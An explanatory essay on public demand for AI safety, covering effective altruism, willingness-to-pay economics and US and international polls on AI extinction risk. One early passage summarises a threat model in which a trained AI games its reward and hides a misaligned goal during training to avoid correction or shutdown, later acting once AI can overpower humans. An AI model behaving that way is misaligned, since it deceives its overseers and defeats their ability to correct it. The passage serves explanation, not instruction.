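# Public Demand for AI Safety: Who Wants Lower Extinction Risk, and What They Would Pay

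## What does it mean to say that AI safety is in demand?

Public demand for AI safety is the amount of protection from artificial intelligence that people want, given what it costs them. AI safety here means the research, testing and rules that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, chiefly human extinction. Many people regard it as a special concern of effective altruism, a movement of some tens of thousands of people who try to find and fund the ways to do the most good.

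*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It describes AI safety as a good in high demand with "anyone wishing to not be extinct in 10 years". Its argument is that if AI kills everyone, that includes people who are selfish or have never thought about the far future. Nearly everyone alive would therefore gain from a lower risk, and nobody needs an unusual moral outlook to want it.

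What people have reason to want is easily confused with what they do want. Anyone who hopes to be alive in ten years has a reason to want a lower extinction risk, if the risk is real and something can reduce it. Whether people want this enough to give anything up for it depends on what they believe and choose, which cannot be deduced from their interests.

### The risk, and the people who took it up

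Extinction risk from AI is the probability that AI causes the death of every human within a stated period, such as the next hundred years. Much of the literature uses the broader term "existential catastrophe", which covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe how AI could cause one. Developers train a system by rewarding outputs that score well, and the score rarely captures exactly what the developers want. In early, harmless examples, one program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a game level, learned to run to the right wherever the coin was. A much more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to behave well during training,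 because a developer who saw the goal might change it or switch the system off. It could then act on the goal once AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response. Competition between companies and between countries adds to the danger, because whoever most underestimates it is most likely to deploy first. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century, and they concede that the estimates for AI are more speculative than those for nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

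Effective altruism began with charity. Its best-known early advice was to give to whatever saves the most lives per dollar, such as bed nets against malaria. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts the average cost of saving a child's life with bed nets at about $5,500. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), the movement's early figures included Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill; Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell; and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna.

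Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* bases it on three ideas: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and people alive today can make their future better or worse. Strong longtermism holds that the long-run future is *the* key moral priority of the present. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a nuclear war that kills 99.9% of humanity with one that kills 100%. Someone who counts only the people now living would find the two almost equally terrible, but a longtermist would find the second far worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for thousands of years.

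Effective altruism and longtermism both led people to work on AI. Effective altruists look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, and *Effective altruism in depth* counts only a few thousand researchers working to keep AI systems true to human values, against hundreds of thousands or more making the systems more powerful. Longtermists care about extinction because it would eliminate every later generation as well as this one. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* finds that the field was founded on these ideas and grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, with a large amount of money in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried before his exchange went bankrupt. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the work went on for years among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could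 reach, and excluded the public by design. The field's membership therefore reflects who was invited, and is poor evidence of how many outsiders would want AI safety. The membership is also changing, and *The soul of EA is in trouble* laments that people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety.

Surveys that ask about "AI safety" can overstate demand for lower extinction risk, because people can take the phrase to cover any harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and argue that it fits badly with how many of the field's researchers and organisations talk. Under that definition, someone who wants chatbots to stop helping fraudsters wants AI safety, and a survey that asks whether AI should be "safe" will count her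 as wanting it even if she has never considered extinction.

### Demand at a price

In economics, demand is how much of something people want at each price. Nearly everyone would want a lower risk of extinction if it were free, just as nearly everyone wants cleaner air, so we learn little from the wish alone. Demand is high if people still want a lot of it when the price is substantial. They might pay more for AI services, or give up something other than money, for example by waiting longer for a medicine that faster AI might have helped to discover.

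People who discuss public opinion on AI tend to mix up four measures, which ask progressively more of the person who answers:

- Worry is how much a person fears the harm. Saying so costs her nothing.
- Support for a policy is whether she favours a particular rule or programme, such as compulsory testing of new AI models. Survey questions often leave out who would bear the cost.
- Priority is where she places the aim against others, such as cheaper housing or shorter hospital waits, when she cannot have all of them.
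- Willingness to pay is the most money she would give up for a stated cut in the risk.

Suppose a bus driver tells a pollster that AI might well end humanity and that this frightens her. She also favours a law that makes companies test their models before release. But when asked to rank ten problems for the government to work on, she puts AI ninth, below rents, crime and the state of the local hospital, and she says she would not pay $10 a month in extra tax for AI safety research. These answers are consistent. She expects the companies to pay for the tests, her rent is a more immediate worry, and she has no idea whether the research would do any good. She would look like a strong supporter of AI safety if a poll reported only her first two answers, and indifferent if it reported only the last two.

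A person might also report no worry about extinction yet readily pay for a small cut in the risk, much as someone can buy house insurance without ever picturing a fire.

Willingness to pay depends heavily on how much people think their risk would fall. Suppose that a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk from AI, and that the bus driver puts her own chance of dying from AI in the next decade at 1%. The programme would then lower her chance of death by 0.1 percentage points, and suppose she would pay $500 for that. If she instead put the risk at 0.01%, the reduction would be one hundred times smaller and, to be consistent, she should offer about $5, even though she values her life the same in both cases. (Economists derive the value of a statistical life, their standard price for small risks, from trades of this kind.) A low offer may therefore mean that she doubts the danger,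 doubts the programme or is short of money, and does not necessarily mean that she cares little whether she lives.

### The flood wall

Even people with a high willingness to pay may pay nothing. In a river town with 1,000 residents, each might be willing to give up to $50 for a flood wall that costs $20,000. Together they value the wall at $50,000, so it is worth building. But no resident will spend $20,000 alone to get $50 worth of protection. A voluntary collection works little better, because one resident's fair share of $20 is a thousandth of the cost and will almost never decide whether the wall is built. If it is built without her money, it protects her house just as well. If enough residents reason this way, the collection will raise almost no money.

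The wall is a public good because no house behind it can be excluded from its protection, and protecting one house leaves no less protection for the others. Leaving others to pay for such a good is called free riding, and a compulsory tax prevents it. If the town charges each of its 1,000 residents $20 for a wall worth $50 to her, all of them have reason to vote for the tax.

A lower risk of extinction has both features of the wall, since no company could sell it to one customer and withhold it from another. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect markets to supply too little AI safety for this reason. A developer that spends more on safety bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Countries are similarly tempted to rely on each other's efforts. Blomquist and colleagues also describe an exception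 to free riding, taken from the economist Mancur Olson, in which someone with enough at stake may provide the good alone. A factory owner who stood to lose $30,000 in a flood would build the wall himself, even though it would also protect the rest of the town.

The hat is almost useless for measuring demand, because it could be empty both in a town that values the wall at $50,000 and in a town where nobody wants it. Small donations to AI safety are likewise consistent with either high demand or none.

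### Asking people and watching them

Economists estimate what people would pay either from their answers to surveys (stated preference) or from what they do (revealed preference). As examples of revealed preference, Shulman and Thornley mention purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, and the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs such as servicing nuclear reactors. United States agencies rely mainly on wages to value safety, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys.

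Survey answers don't commit people to anything, and many people who tell pollsters they worry about genetically modified food still eat it. That is a reason to look at behaviour instead. But nobody sells reductions in extinction risk, so there are no purchases to examine, and the behaviour we can observe is hard to interpret. Yglesias, for example, has written that he takes the risk from AI seriously. Yet as he reports in Slow Boring, his newsletter gives 10% of its subscription revenue to a fund for global health, and he has written more about pandemics than about AI. Someone who studied his accounts would conclude that he cares about global health and hardly at all about AI. He says he has already done nearly everything useful he can about AI, because repeating himself would help nobody, whereas a health charity can always use more money.

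Countries give up some of their own consumption to save strangers' lives through foreign aid. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* infers from this how much they should be ready to spend on an AI safety programme that might save everyone. The inference shows what governments would pay if they treated the two cases alike, but they may well not, particularly if they doubt that the programme saves anyone.

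### Two readings of the claim

On one reading, wanting to avoid extinction is ordinary, and effective altruists merely noticed a danger early. Scott Alexander argued along these lines in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He told readers under about 50 that misaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know", and saw no need to begin by discussing people in the year 30,000. Yglesias offers an analogy in Slow Boring. Suppose workers on a bed net programme discovered a new malaria parasite that would probably wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. They would need to convince the world that the parasite exists, but they would not need to convert anyone to the philosophy of giving that led them to study malaria. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument from economics. They think even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to hope for more government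 effort against catastrophes, including AI disasters.

Self-interest gives people little reason to want some of the things longtermists want. Shulman and Thornley give the example of sealed refuges whose inhabitants would rebuild civilisation after a disaster, which do almost nothing for people who expect to die outside them. Longtermism can also change how people rank causes. Alexander imagines a choice between rescuing 1 billion people from poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good to someone who counts only the living, since each is worth 100 million lives. A longtermist would clearly choose to prevent the war. Alexander thinks such closely balanced choices are rare in practice. The AI forecaster Eli Lifland, whose argument Yglesias discusses, concluded that people do have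 to count future generations to put existential risk first. Even if Lifland is right, a person can want a lower risk without ranking it above every other cause.

The opposing view is that the wish is real but does not amount to high demand. Yglesias himself calls the prediction of extinction within a few decades very controversial, and people who reject that prediction will not pay much to prevent extinction. MacAskill, replying to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, reported that plenty of people hate the idea of AI risk and take it for a fixation of the technology industry or a doomsday cult. He also raised a difficulty that seems to me more serious for the appeal to self-interest.

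People who care only about the present may want AI sooner if they learn how much it could do for them, including lengthening their lives, and judge the risk of misalignment small by comparison. Self-interest can therefore favor either speed or caution, depending on how likely a person thinks each outcome is. According to *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety*, regulation of AI is popular but not yet salient enough to make most lawmakers act, though that will probably change once AI starts to affect jobs.

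Much of the disagreement is about whose beliefs count. The first reading describes what people would want if they accepted that the danger was real, and the second describes what they want given what they believe today. The two can give different answers in the flood wall example. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 residents think the river will never flood and would pay nothing. The other 500 together still value the wall at $25,000, which is more than it costs, but a vote on a $20 tax for everyone ends in a tie. With 700 doubters, the total value based on present beliefs falls to $15,000, which is less than the wall costs, even though all 1,000 residents will wish they had built it if the river floods.

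Low spending on AI safety could reflect either free riding or indifference. A better test would be a survey asking how much people would accept as a charge on everyone to cut a stated risk by a stated amount, and how large they think the risk is. Substantial offers from people who have never heard of longtermism would suggest free riding. If even people who accept that the danger is real and expect the programme to work offered little, indifference would look more likely.

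## How many people think AI could end humanity?

Most Americans think AI could destroy humanity, and about one in six think it almost certainly will. The share whose views fall between those two depends largely on the poll's wording.

The fullest recent figures come from an online poll of 2,064 US adults that the London research firm Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Asked how great a risk AI poses to humanity, 17% said it will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). A Polish news report, Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. The remaining 15% presumably had no opinion.

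Politico added up the first three answers and reported that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes this line. The total combines people who expect the end of humanity with people who see a moderate risk of it. Without the moderate answers, it falls to 37%. Taken literally, though, "could" also covers people who see a very small risk, which raises the total to 78%. Only 7% rule it out.

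Blaze Media also reports the answers by 2024 presidential vote. Among Donald Trump's voters, 61% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, compared with 72% of Kamala Harris's voters. Most of the difference comes from the "significant risk" answer, which 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose. In both groups, 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while 27% of Trump voters and 29% of Harris voters saw a moderate risk.

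Public First then asked whether AI development should pause or continue. *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, says respondents could choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it because advanced AI could bring major benefits. Respondents preferred a pause by 48% to 31%, and 22% did not know. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

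People's beliefs about extinction risk only loosely match their views on a pause. Among Americans, 63% see at least a moderate risk and 48% want a pause, so at least 15% see such a risk but did not choose the pause. Others may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to extinction. For example, someone who fears for her job could also say that AI is good enough already.

News around the time of Public First's poll may have led some people to report a fear that they first felt that week. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. According to Cumhuriyet, about half of the respondents thought that AI executives sincerely believe their own warnings about the end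 of humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But the fear was already common in October 2025, when YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

### Belief since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to effective altruism, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, found 70% agreement with the same wording. Rethink Priorities also surveyed 2,444 US adults that year, and most said AI worried them very little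 in their daily lives. These answers are compatible, since many people want governments to prevent nuclear war but rarely think about it.

The two organisations' results for the same sentence in the same year differ by 11 percentage points, so a difference between one pollster's figure in 2023 and another's in 2026 is not good evidence of a trend.

YouGov offers a better comparison, because it has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 43% of the 1,989 adults surveyed that November were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% on the same wording a year later, among 1,110 adults. Concern therefore fell during 2024, even though AI systems improved a great deal that year, and YouGov found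 that it rose again after March 2025.

The increase since 2023 comes mostly from liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If moderates now fall somewhere between the two groups, the national share is higher than it was in November 2023.

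One possible explanation is that liberals have taken the experts' warnings more seriously while conservatives have followed Trump, who has called the warnings a hoax. Another is that some people answer a question about extinction by expressing their general opinion of AI. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 gives some support to the second explanation. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI is bad for society. The parties were in the same order on extinction, with 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk. But we would expect the same pattern if people who fear extinction conclude that AI is bad for society, and we can't tell from the poll which opinion influences the other.

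General unease about AI has been steadier. In late 2024, 53% of the adults in the MarketingProfs report said they felt cautious about advances in AI. In spring 2026, 54% of the 1,099 adult citizens surveyed by YouGov (2026) chose "cautious" to describe their feelings about AI, and 47% chose "concerned".

### How wording changes the figure

Whether a poll counts someone as fearing extinction from AI can depend on how it words the question. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone this century. She might well tell Public First that the risk is moderate, or even significant, because 5% is a lot for an outcome that bad. She could also tell YouGov that she is very concerned, and agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement. But if a pollster asked whether extinction from AI is likely, she would have to say no. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't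 care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of this kind by the magazine The Argument, and the nurse would not be among the 27% of its 3,008 registered voters who said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

The American results, from the strictest wording to the loosest, are:

| Answer | Date | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | September 2026 | 17% | Blaze Media |
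| Extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity, or almost certainly will | September 2026 | 37% | Blaze Media |
| It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | October 2025 | 53% | SmarterArticles |
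| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | September 2026 | 63% | Common Dreams |
| AI poses at least a very small risk of destroying humanity | September 2026 | 78% | Interia |

The 61-point gap between the strictest and loosest figures comes entirely from which answers we count as believing that AI could end humanity. Both figures come from the same people answering the same question, so differences in sampling or news coverage cannot explain the gap.

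The 27% and 53% results are harder to reconcile, because both measure how many people called the outcome likely. Part of the difference may come from the word "destroy". To "destroy humanity" could mean to kill everyone, but it could also mean to wreck civilisation or to strip people of whatever makes them human, and someone who expects either of those might still doubt that humans will go extinct. The Yahoo poll also counted people who said "somewhat likely", an answer that doesn't require much confidence.

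The Yahoo poll also included other predictions about AI. According to Android Central, 64% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, 63% that humans will lose control of it, and 60% that it will help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. Majorities therefore accepted both the most hopeful and the most frightening predictions. At least 13% must have thought it at least somewhat likely both that AI would help with such problems and that it would destroy humanity. They may believe that AI will do one and then the other, but it is also plausible that some people say "somewhat likely" to nearly any dramatic statement about AI. A pollster could check this by adding a dramatic claim that experts consider absurd and counting how many people accept it.

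Questions about concern have a different problem. "How concerned are you?" can mean "how worried are you, given how likely you think this is?" or "how bad would it be if this happened?" The nurse might be very concerned in the second sense and only slightly in the first. A fatalist who is sure that AI will kill everyone could honestly say he isn't concerned at all. We therefore can't convert a level of concern into a probability. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but this isn't evidence that 73% expect one.

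Answers about concern are not always logically consistent either. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that *a technology* would cause the end of the human race. The question did not name AI. In November 2023, 43% were concerned about AI alone. The broader question should draw more concern, because it covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. Opinion may have changed in the more than two years between the surveys. The wording may also matter, since "artificial intelligence" may bring a vivid danger to mind while "technology" makes people think of everyday devices such as phones.

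Few of these questions specify a time period, though the answer can depend heavily on it. If the chance of extinction from AI were 1% every year, it would be about 10% over a decade, 63% over a century, and close to 100% over a long enough period. Someone who believed this could truthfully call extinction unlikely within ten years and almost certain "one day". A person's fear that AI will one day destroy humanity is therefore weak evidence of how much they would pay for protection during the next ten years.

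The 59% and 70% from 2023 measure support for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction. They set no lower limit on how likely people thought extinction was, so they are weaker evidence of that than estimates are. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can sensibly support the goal, since governments spend money on less likely dangers. The table omits both figures because including them would have been misleading.

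Some questions contain a condition. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Half thought significant harm to humanity from advanced AI was very likely "if developed without proper safeguards". A person who expects companies to build good safeguards could say yes and still feel quite safe. Significant harm to humanity also need not involve extinction. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but that could include harm short of extinction, such as an AI system crashing a hospital's computers.

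The most useful figures for estimating demand are probably those near the middle of the table, from 27% to 37% of Americans. These people regard extinction as a serious possibility but need not be certain of it. The wider total of 63% surely includes many others who would want protection, because a 5% chance of dying is far larger than most risks people insure against. But "moderate risk" might mean 1% to one respondent and 40% to another, and Public First did not ask for a number.

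### Who answers the polls

Pollsters differ in how they find people as well as in what they ask. Many online polls use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. The pollster weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for every difference, because people who volunteer may use AI more, or read more news about it, than others of the same age and education.

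Ipsos used a stronger method for the ABC News/Washington Post poll. It recruits its KnowledgePanel by drawing home addresses at random, so people cannot sign themselves up. In that poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, close to the 37% in the Politico poll who saw a significant risk or thought destruction almost certain. The wording was different and the news had changed by October, so the match is only suggestive. But if online volunteers had been much more fearful than other Americans, we would expect a much larger gap.

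Another common worry about opt-in panels is that some people click through surveys without paying attention, just to collect the reward. If they clicked at random, each of the six possible answers, counting "don't know", would get about 17% of their responses. The share of respondents who said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity was also 17%, so random clickers would barely change that figure. They would raise the share who saw no risk, which was the rarest answer at 7%. But people who always choose the first or most extreme option could have inflated the 17%.

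A poll's margin of error covers only the chance variation in a random sample. Bryson Gillette reports a margin of 2.2 percentage points for its 2,000 interviews. If the samples were about that size, the gap between 59% and 70% agreement with the 2023 statement is too large to be explained by chance alone. Differences in the answer options, the preceding questions and how respondents were chosen are more likely causes.

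### Outside the United States

Politico also polled other countries in mid-September 2026. A Russian news report, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, describes a survey of 12,407 adults in six countries and gives the shares who fear uncontrolled AI development as 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France and 45.1% in Germany. These figures probably show support for a pause instead, because the report's US figure, 47.7%, rounds to the 48% of Americans who wanted a pause and matches none of their answers about risk.

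If so, opinion in these countries is close to American opinion on what to do, but we still do not know how many of their people expect extinction. We cannot infer that number from support for a pause, since 48% of American respondents wanted a pause while 37% saw a significant risk or worse. Worry has also been rising in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the same series of warnings that preceded the Politico poll.

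In an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults, 59% said fears that AI may escape human control are justified (18% definitely justified and 41% rather justified), while 31% thought them exaggerated. The science publication Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field ran the survey from 3 to 6 November 2026, as Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports. The 59% is close to the 63% of Americans who told YouGov in October 2025 that humans would probably lose control of AI. In the American survey, 10 points fewer thought that AI would destroy humanity, so a Russian question about extinction would probably also have drawn a lower figure than 59%.

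The share of Russians who called the fears justified rose with age, from 49% among people under 30 to 68% among those over 60. In the United States, younger people are more negative about AI in general. In the October poll, 65% of Americans under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions are too different to compare directly, but the results are a reason not to assume that the same kinds of people worry about AI everywhere.

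None of these surveys covers China, a serious gap because the country has some of the leading AI developers and more than a billion people whose lives are equally at stake. Any claim about how much people worldwide fear extinction from AI therefore rests on data from a few countries, most of them rich and Western.

### Could effective altruists explain the figures?

The published results break answers down by vote, ideology, age or knowledge of AI, but not by whether respondents are effective altruists. Still, the movement is too small to change the results much. Even if it had 100,000 members, all of them American adults, they would make up about 0.04% of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. A random sample of 2,064 would contain fewer than one on average, or about eight if they were ten times as likely as other people to take part. If all eight said that AI will almost certainly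 destroy humanity, they would add at most 0.4 percentage points to the result. About 350 people gave that answer in the Politico poll, and about 1,300 saw at least a moderate risk.

Effective altruists could have influenced the figures indirectly by persuading other people, since some of the arguments about AI that now appear in the news began among them. This probably explains some of the public's belief, but the belief is still real. Similarly, most people who think smoking causes cancer learned it, directly or indirectly, from a small number of researchers, and they want to avoid cancer for their own reasons.

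People who say they know more about AI also seem to be more concerned about it. In the survey from late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Some of them may overrate their knowledge, and some may have learned about AI because it already frightened them. In YouGov's survey of March 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, close to the 41% of all adults who were.

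## How highly does the public rank preventing extinction?

Most people want governments to do much more to prevent human extinction. But when they have to choose between problems, they tend to put healthcare, poverty and education first, and few mention AI unless a pollster brings it up.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The researchers asked about extinction from any cause, with AI as one example alongside nuclear war, asteroid impacts and engineered pandemics, so the results show how people rank human survival in general, not how much of their concern is about AI. Because the participants were volunteers from online panels, the percentages below are not national estimates.

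### Five studies of extinction as a priority

The first study, in July 2022, surveyed 185 Americans. Of these, 69% said human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 25% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 6.5% said it would be good. Nearly all (92%) thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The median participant believed the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and wanted it to spend 11%, roughly the share it spends on health care. And 63% agreed that reducing these risks should be the very highest priority of governments and society.

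Other answers from the same people conflict with that one. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, but the median chance they would require before making its prevention the very highest priority was 30%. For 71% of them, the required chance was higher than their own estimate, so by their own standard preventing extinction should not come first. Since 63% gave the earlier answer, at least 34% of the sample must be in both groups.

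*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* surveyed 395 Americans in 2018. They thought the government should give preventing extinction far more priority than it does, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% over 100 years. A reader objected that people can, without giving anything up, agree that a single problem deserves top priority, and might say so about several problems in a row. The reader suspected that the respondents would have said the same about education or healthcare.

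In the second study, 143 people in China answered some of the same questions in February 2023. Their median estimate was 15% and their median requirement 40%, and 70% thought extinction would be bad. Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China than in the United States, but the differences were not statistically significant. The sample was small, and 59 of the 202 people recruited failed an attention check, so the study shows at most that the Chinese answers look much like the American ones.

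A third study made people choose. In March 2024, 251 Americans ranked eight issues from most to least important for society, with these average positions:

| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.6 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.8 |
| Improving education | 3.5 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.2 |
| Improving law and order | 5.1 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.3 |
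| Improving transportation | 5.9 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.7 |

Participants were split over the importance of preventing extinction, which ranked sixth out of eight issues on average. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.7, the largest of any issue. If participants had placed extinction in each of the eight positions equally often, the standard deviation would have been only 2.3, so many must have put it at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom.

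The participants also rated who could meaningfully reduce the risk, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.8 on average, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. Someone who thinks this way can want the risk reduced and still see no point in acting herself.

### Two attempts to change the ranking

In two experiments in early 2023, Coleman and colleagues tried to persuade people to give preventing extinction a higher priority. The first had 1,000 American participants. Some of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to the whole human race. The other participants were asked only about the human race. The researchers hoped that thinking about the city first would make people notice how much more is at stake in extinction.

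It lowered the median chance people required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. That is still very high if you multiply the chance by the number of deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so by that reasoning a participant who required a 10% chance for the city should require about 0.001% for humanity.

But the lower bar did not detectably change what people would fund. All participants rated how they would divide limited resources between extinction prevention and each of five current issues (healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness), from −3, strongly favouring the current issue, to +3, strongly favouring extinction prevention. The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

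The other experiment, with 568 Americans, gave some of them a 10-to-15-minute lesson on calculating expected value, which means multiplying how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. One exercise showed that it was worth paying to prepare for a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but could kill thousands of people. Afterwards, 85% of those who took the lesson solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method for the remaining questions. The average priority score was −0.69 among people who took the lesson and −0.68 among those who did not. The lesson lowered estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 5% among those who took it and 12% among the rest, whereas the researchers had hoped it would raise them.

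Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. They also say participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or may have been reasoning roughly this way already.

The public's priorities may not be fixed, since the averages differed between the two experiments. Without any intervention, participants in the city experiment leaned slightly towards extinction prevention (0.54), and those in the other experiment leaned slightly against it (−0.68), on the same scale and with the same five issues. One difference is that participants in the city experiment estimated the chance of extinction after dividing the resources, while those in the other experiment estimated it before. People who have just given a low estimate may feel less urgency. If so, the order of the questions had a larger effect than either argument.

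The two experiments also gave people no new evidence about the danger. A lesson in multiplication is unlikely to change the mind of someone who thinks extinction is improbable, and we can infer little from its failure about how that person would respond to a serious AI accident.

### Everyone, or nearly everyone

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. According to Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), he thought going from near-extinction to extinction was worse than going from peace to near-extinction, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

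Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced Parfit's nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the non-extinction case from 99% to 80% of humanity, to make a recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last. Those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. Schubert and colleagues describe anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

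Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans judged the second step worse. Anyone who compares the steps by number of deaths will agree with the majority, because the first kills 80% of humanity and the second kills the remaining 20%.

Other participants saw altered versions of the question. The table shows what share of each group found extinction uniquely bad, counting only participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

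| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Humanity has a wonderful future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

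The zebra and sterilisation versions, which were meant to draw attention away from people dying, led more participants to find extinction uniquely bad, although the American result for sterilisation could be chance. Mentioning the long term doubled the share in both countries. The share rose most when the researchers described a future without war, crime or depression, which survivors of the lesser catastrophe would also reach in time. So most people can arrive at the longtermist answer if they believe the future will be very good. But in a separate study in the same paper, 183 Americans on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

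The researchers recruited the 71 people in the last column through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups on existential risk. All of them named reducing this risk as their most important cause. The group is small and self-selected, but the gap between 86% and about 20% is far too large for that alone to explain, so people devoted to preventing extinction do think about it differently from most people.

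Among the 183 Americans, 78% said extinction would be bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 out of 7. Together with the answers to the plain version of Parfit's question, this means that most people see the deaths of everyone now alive as reason enough to prevent extinction, and don't think the loss of future generations outweighs those deaths.

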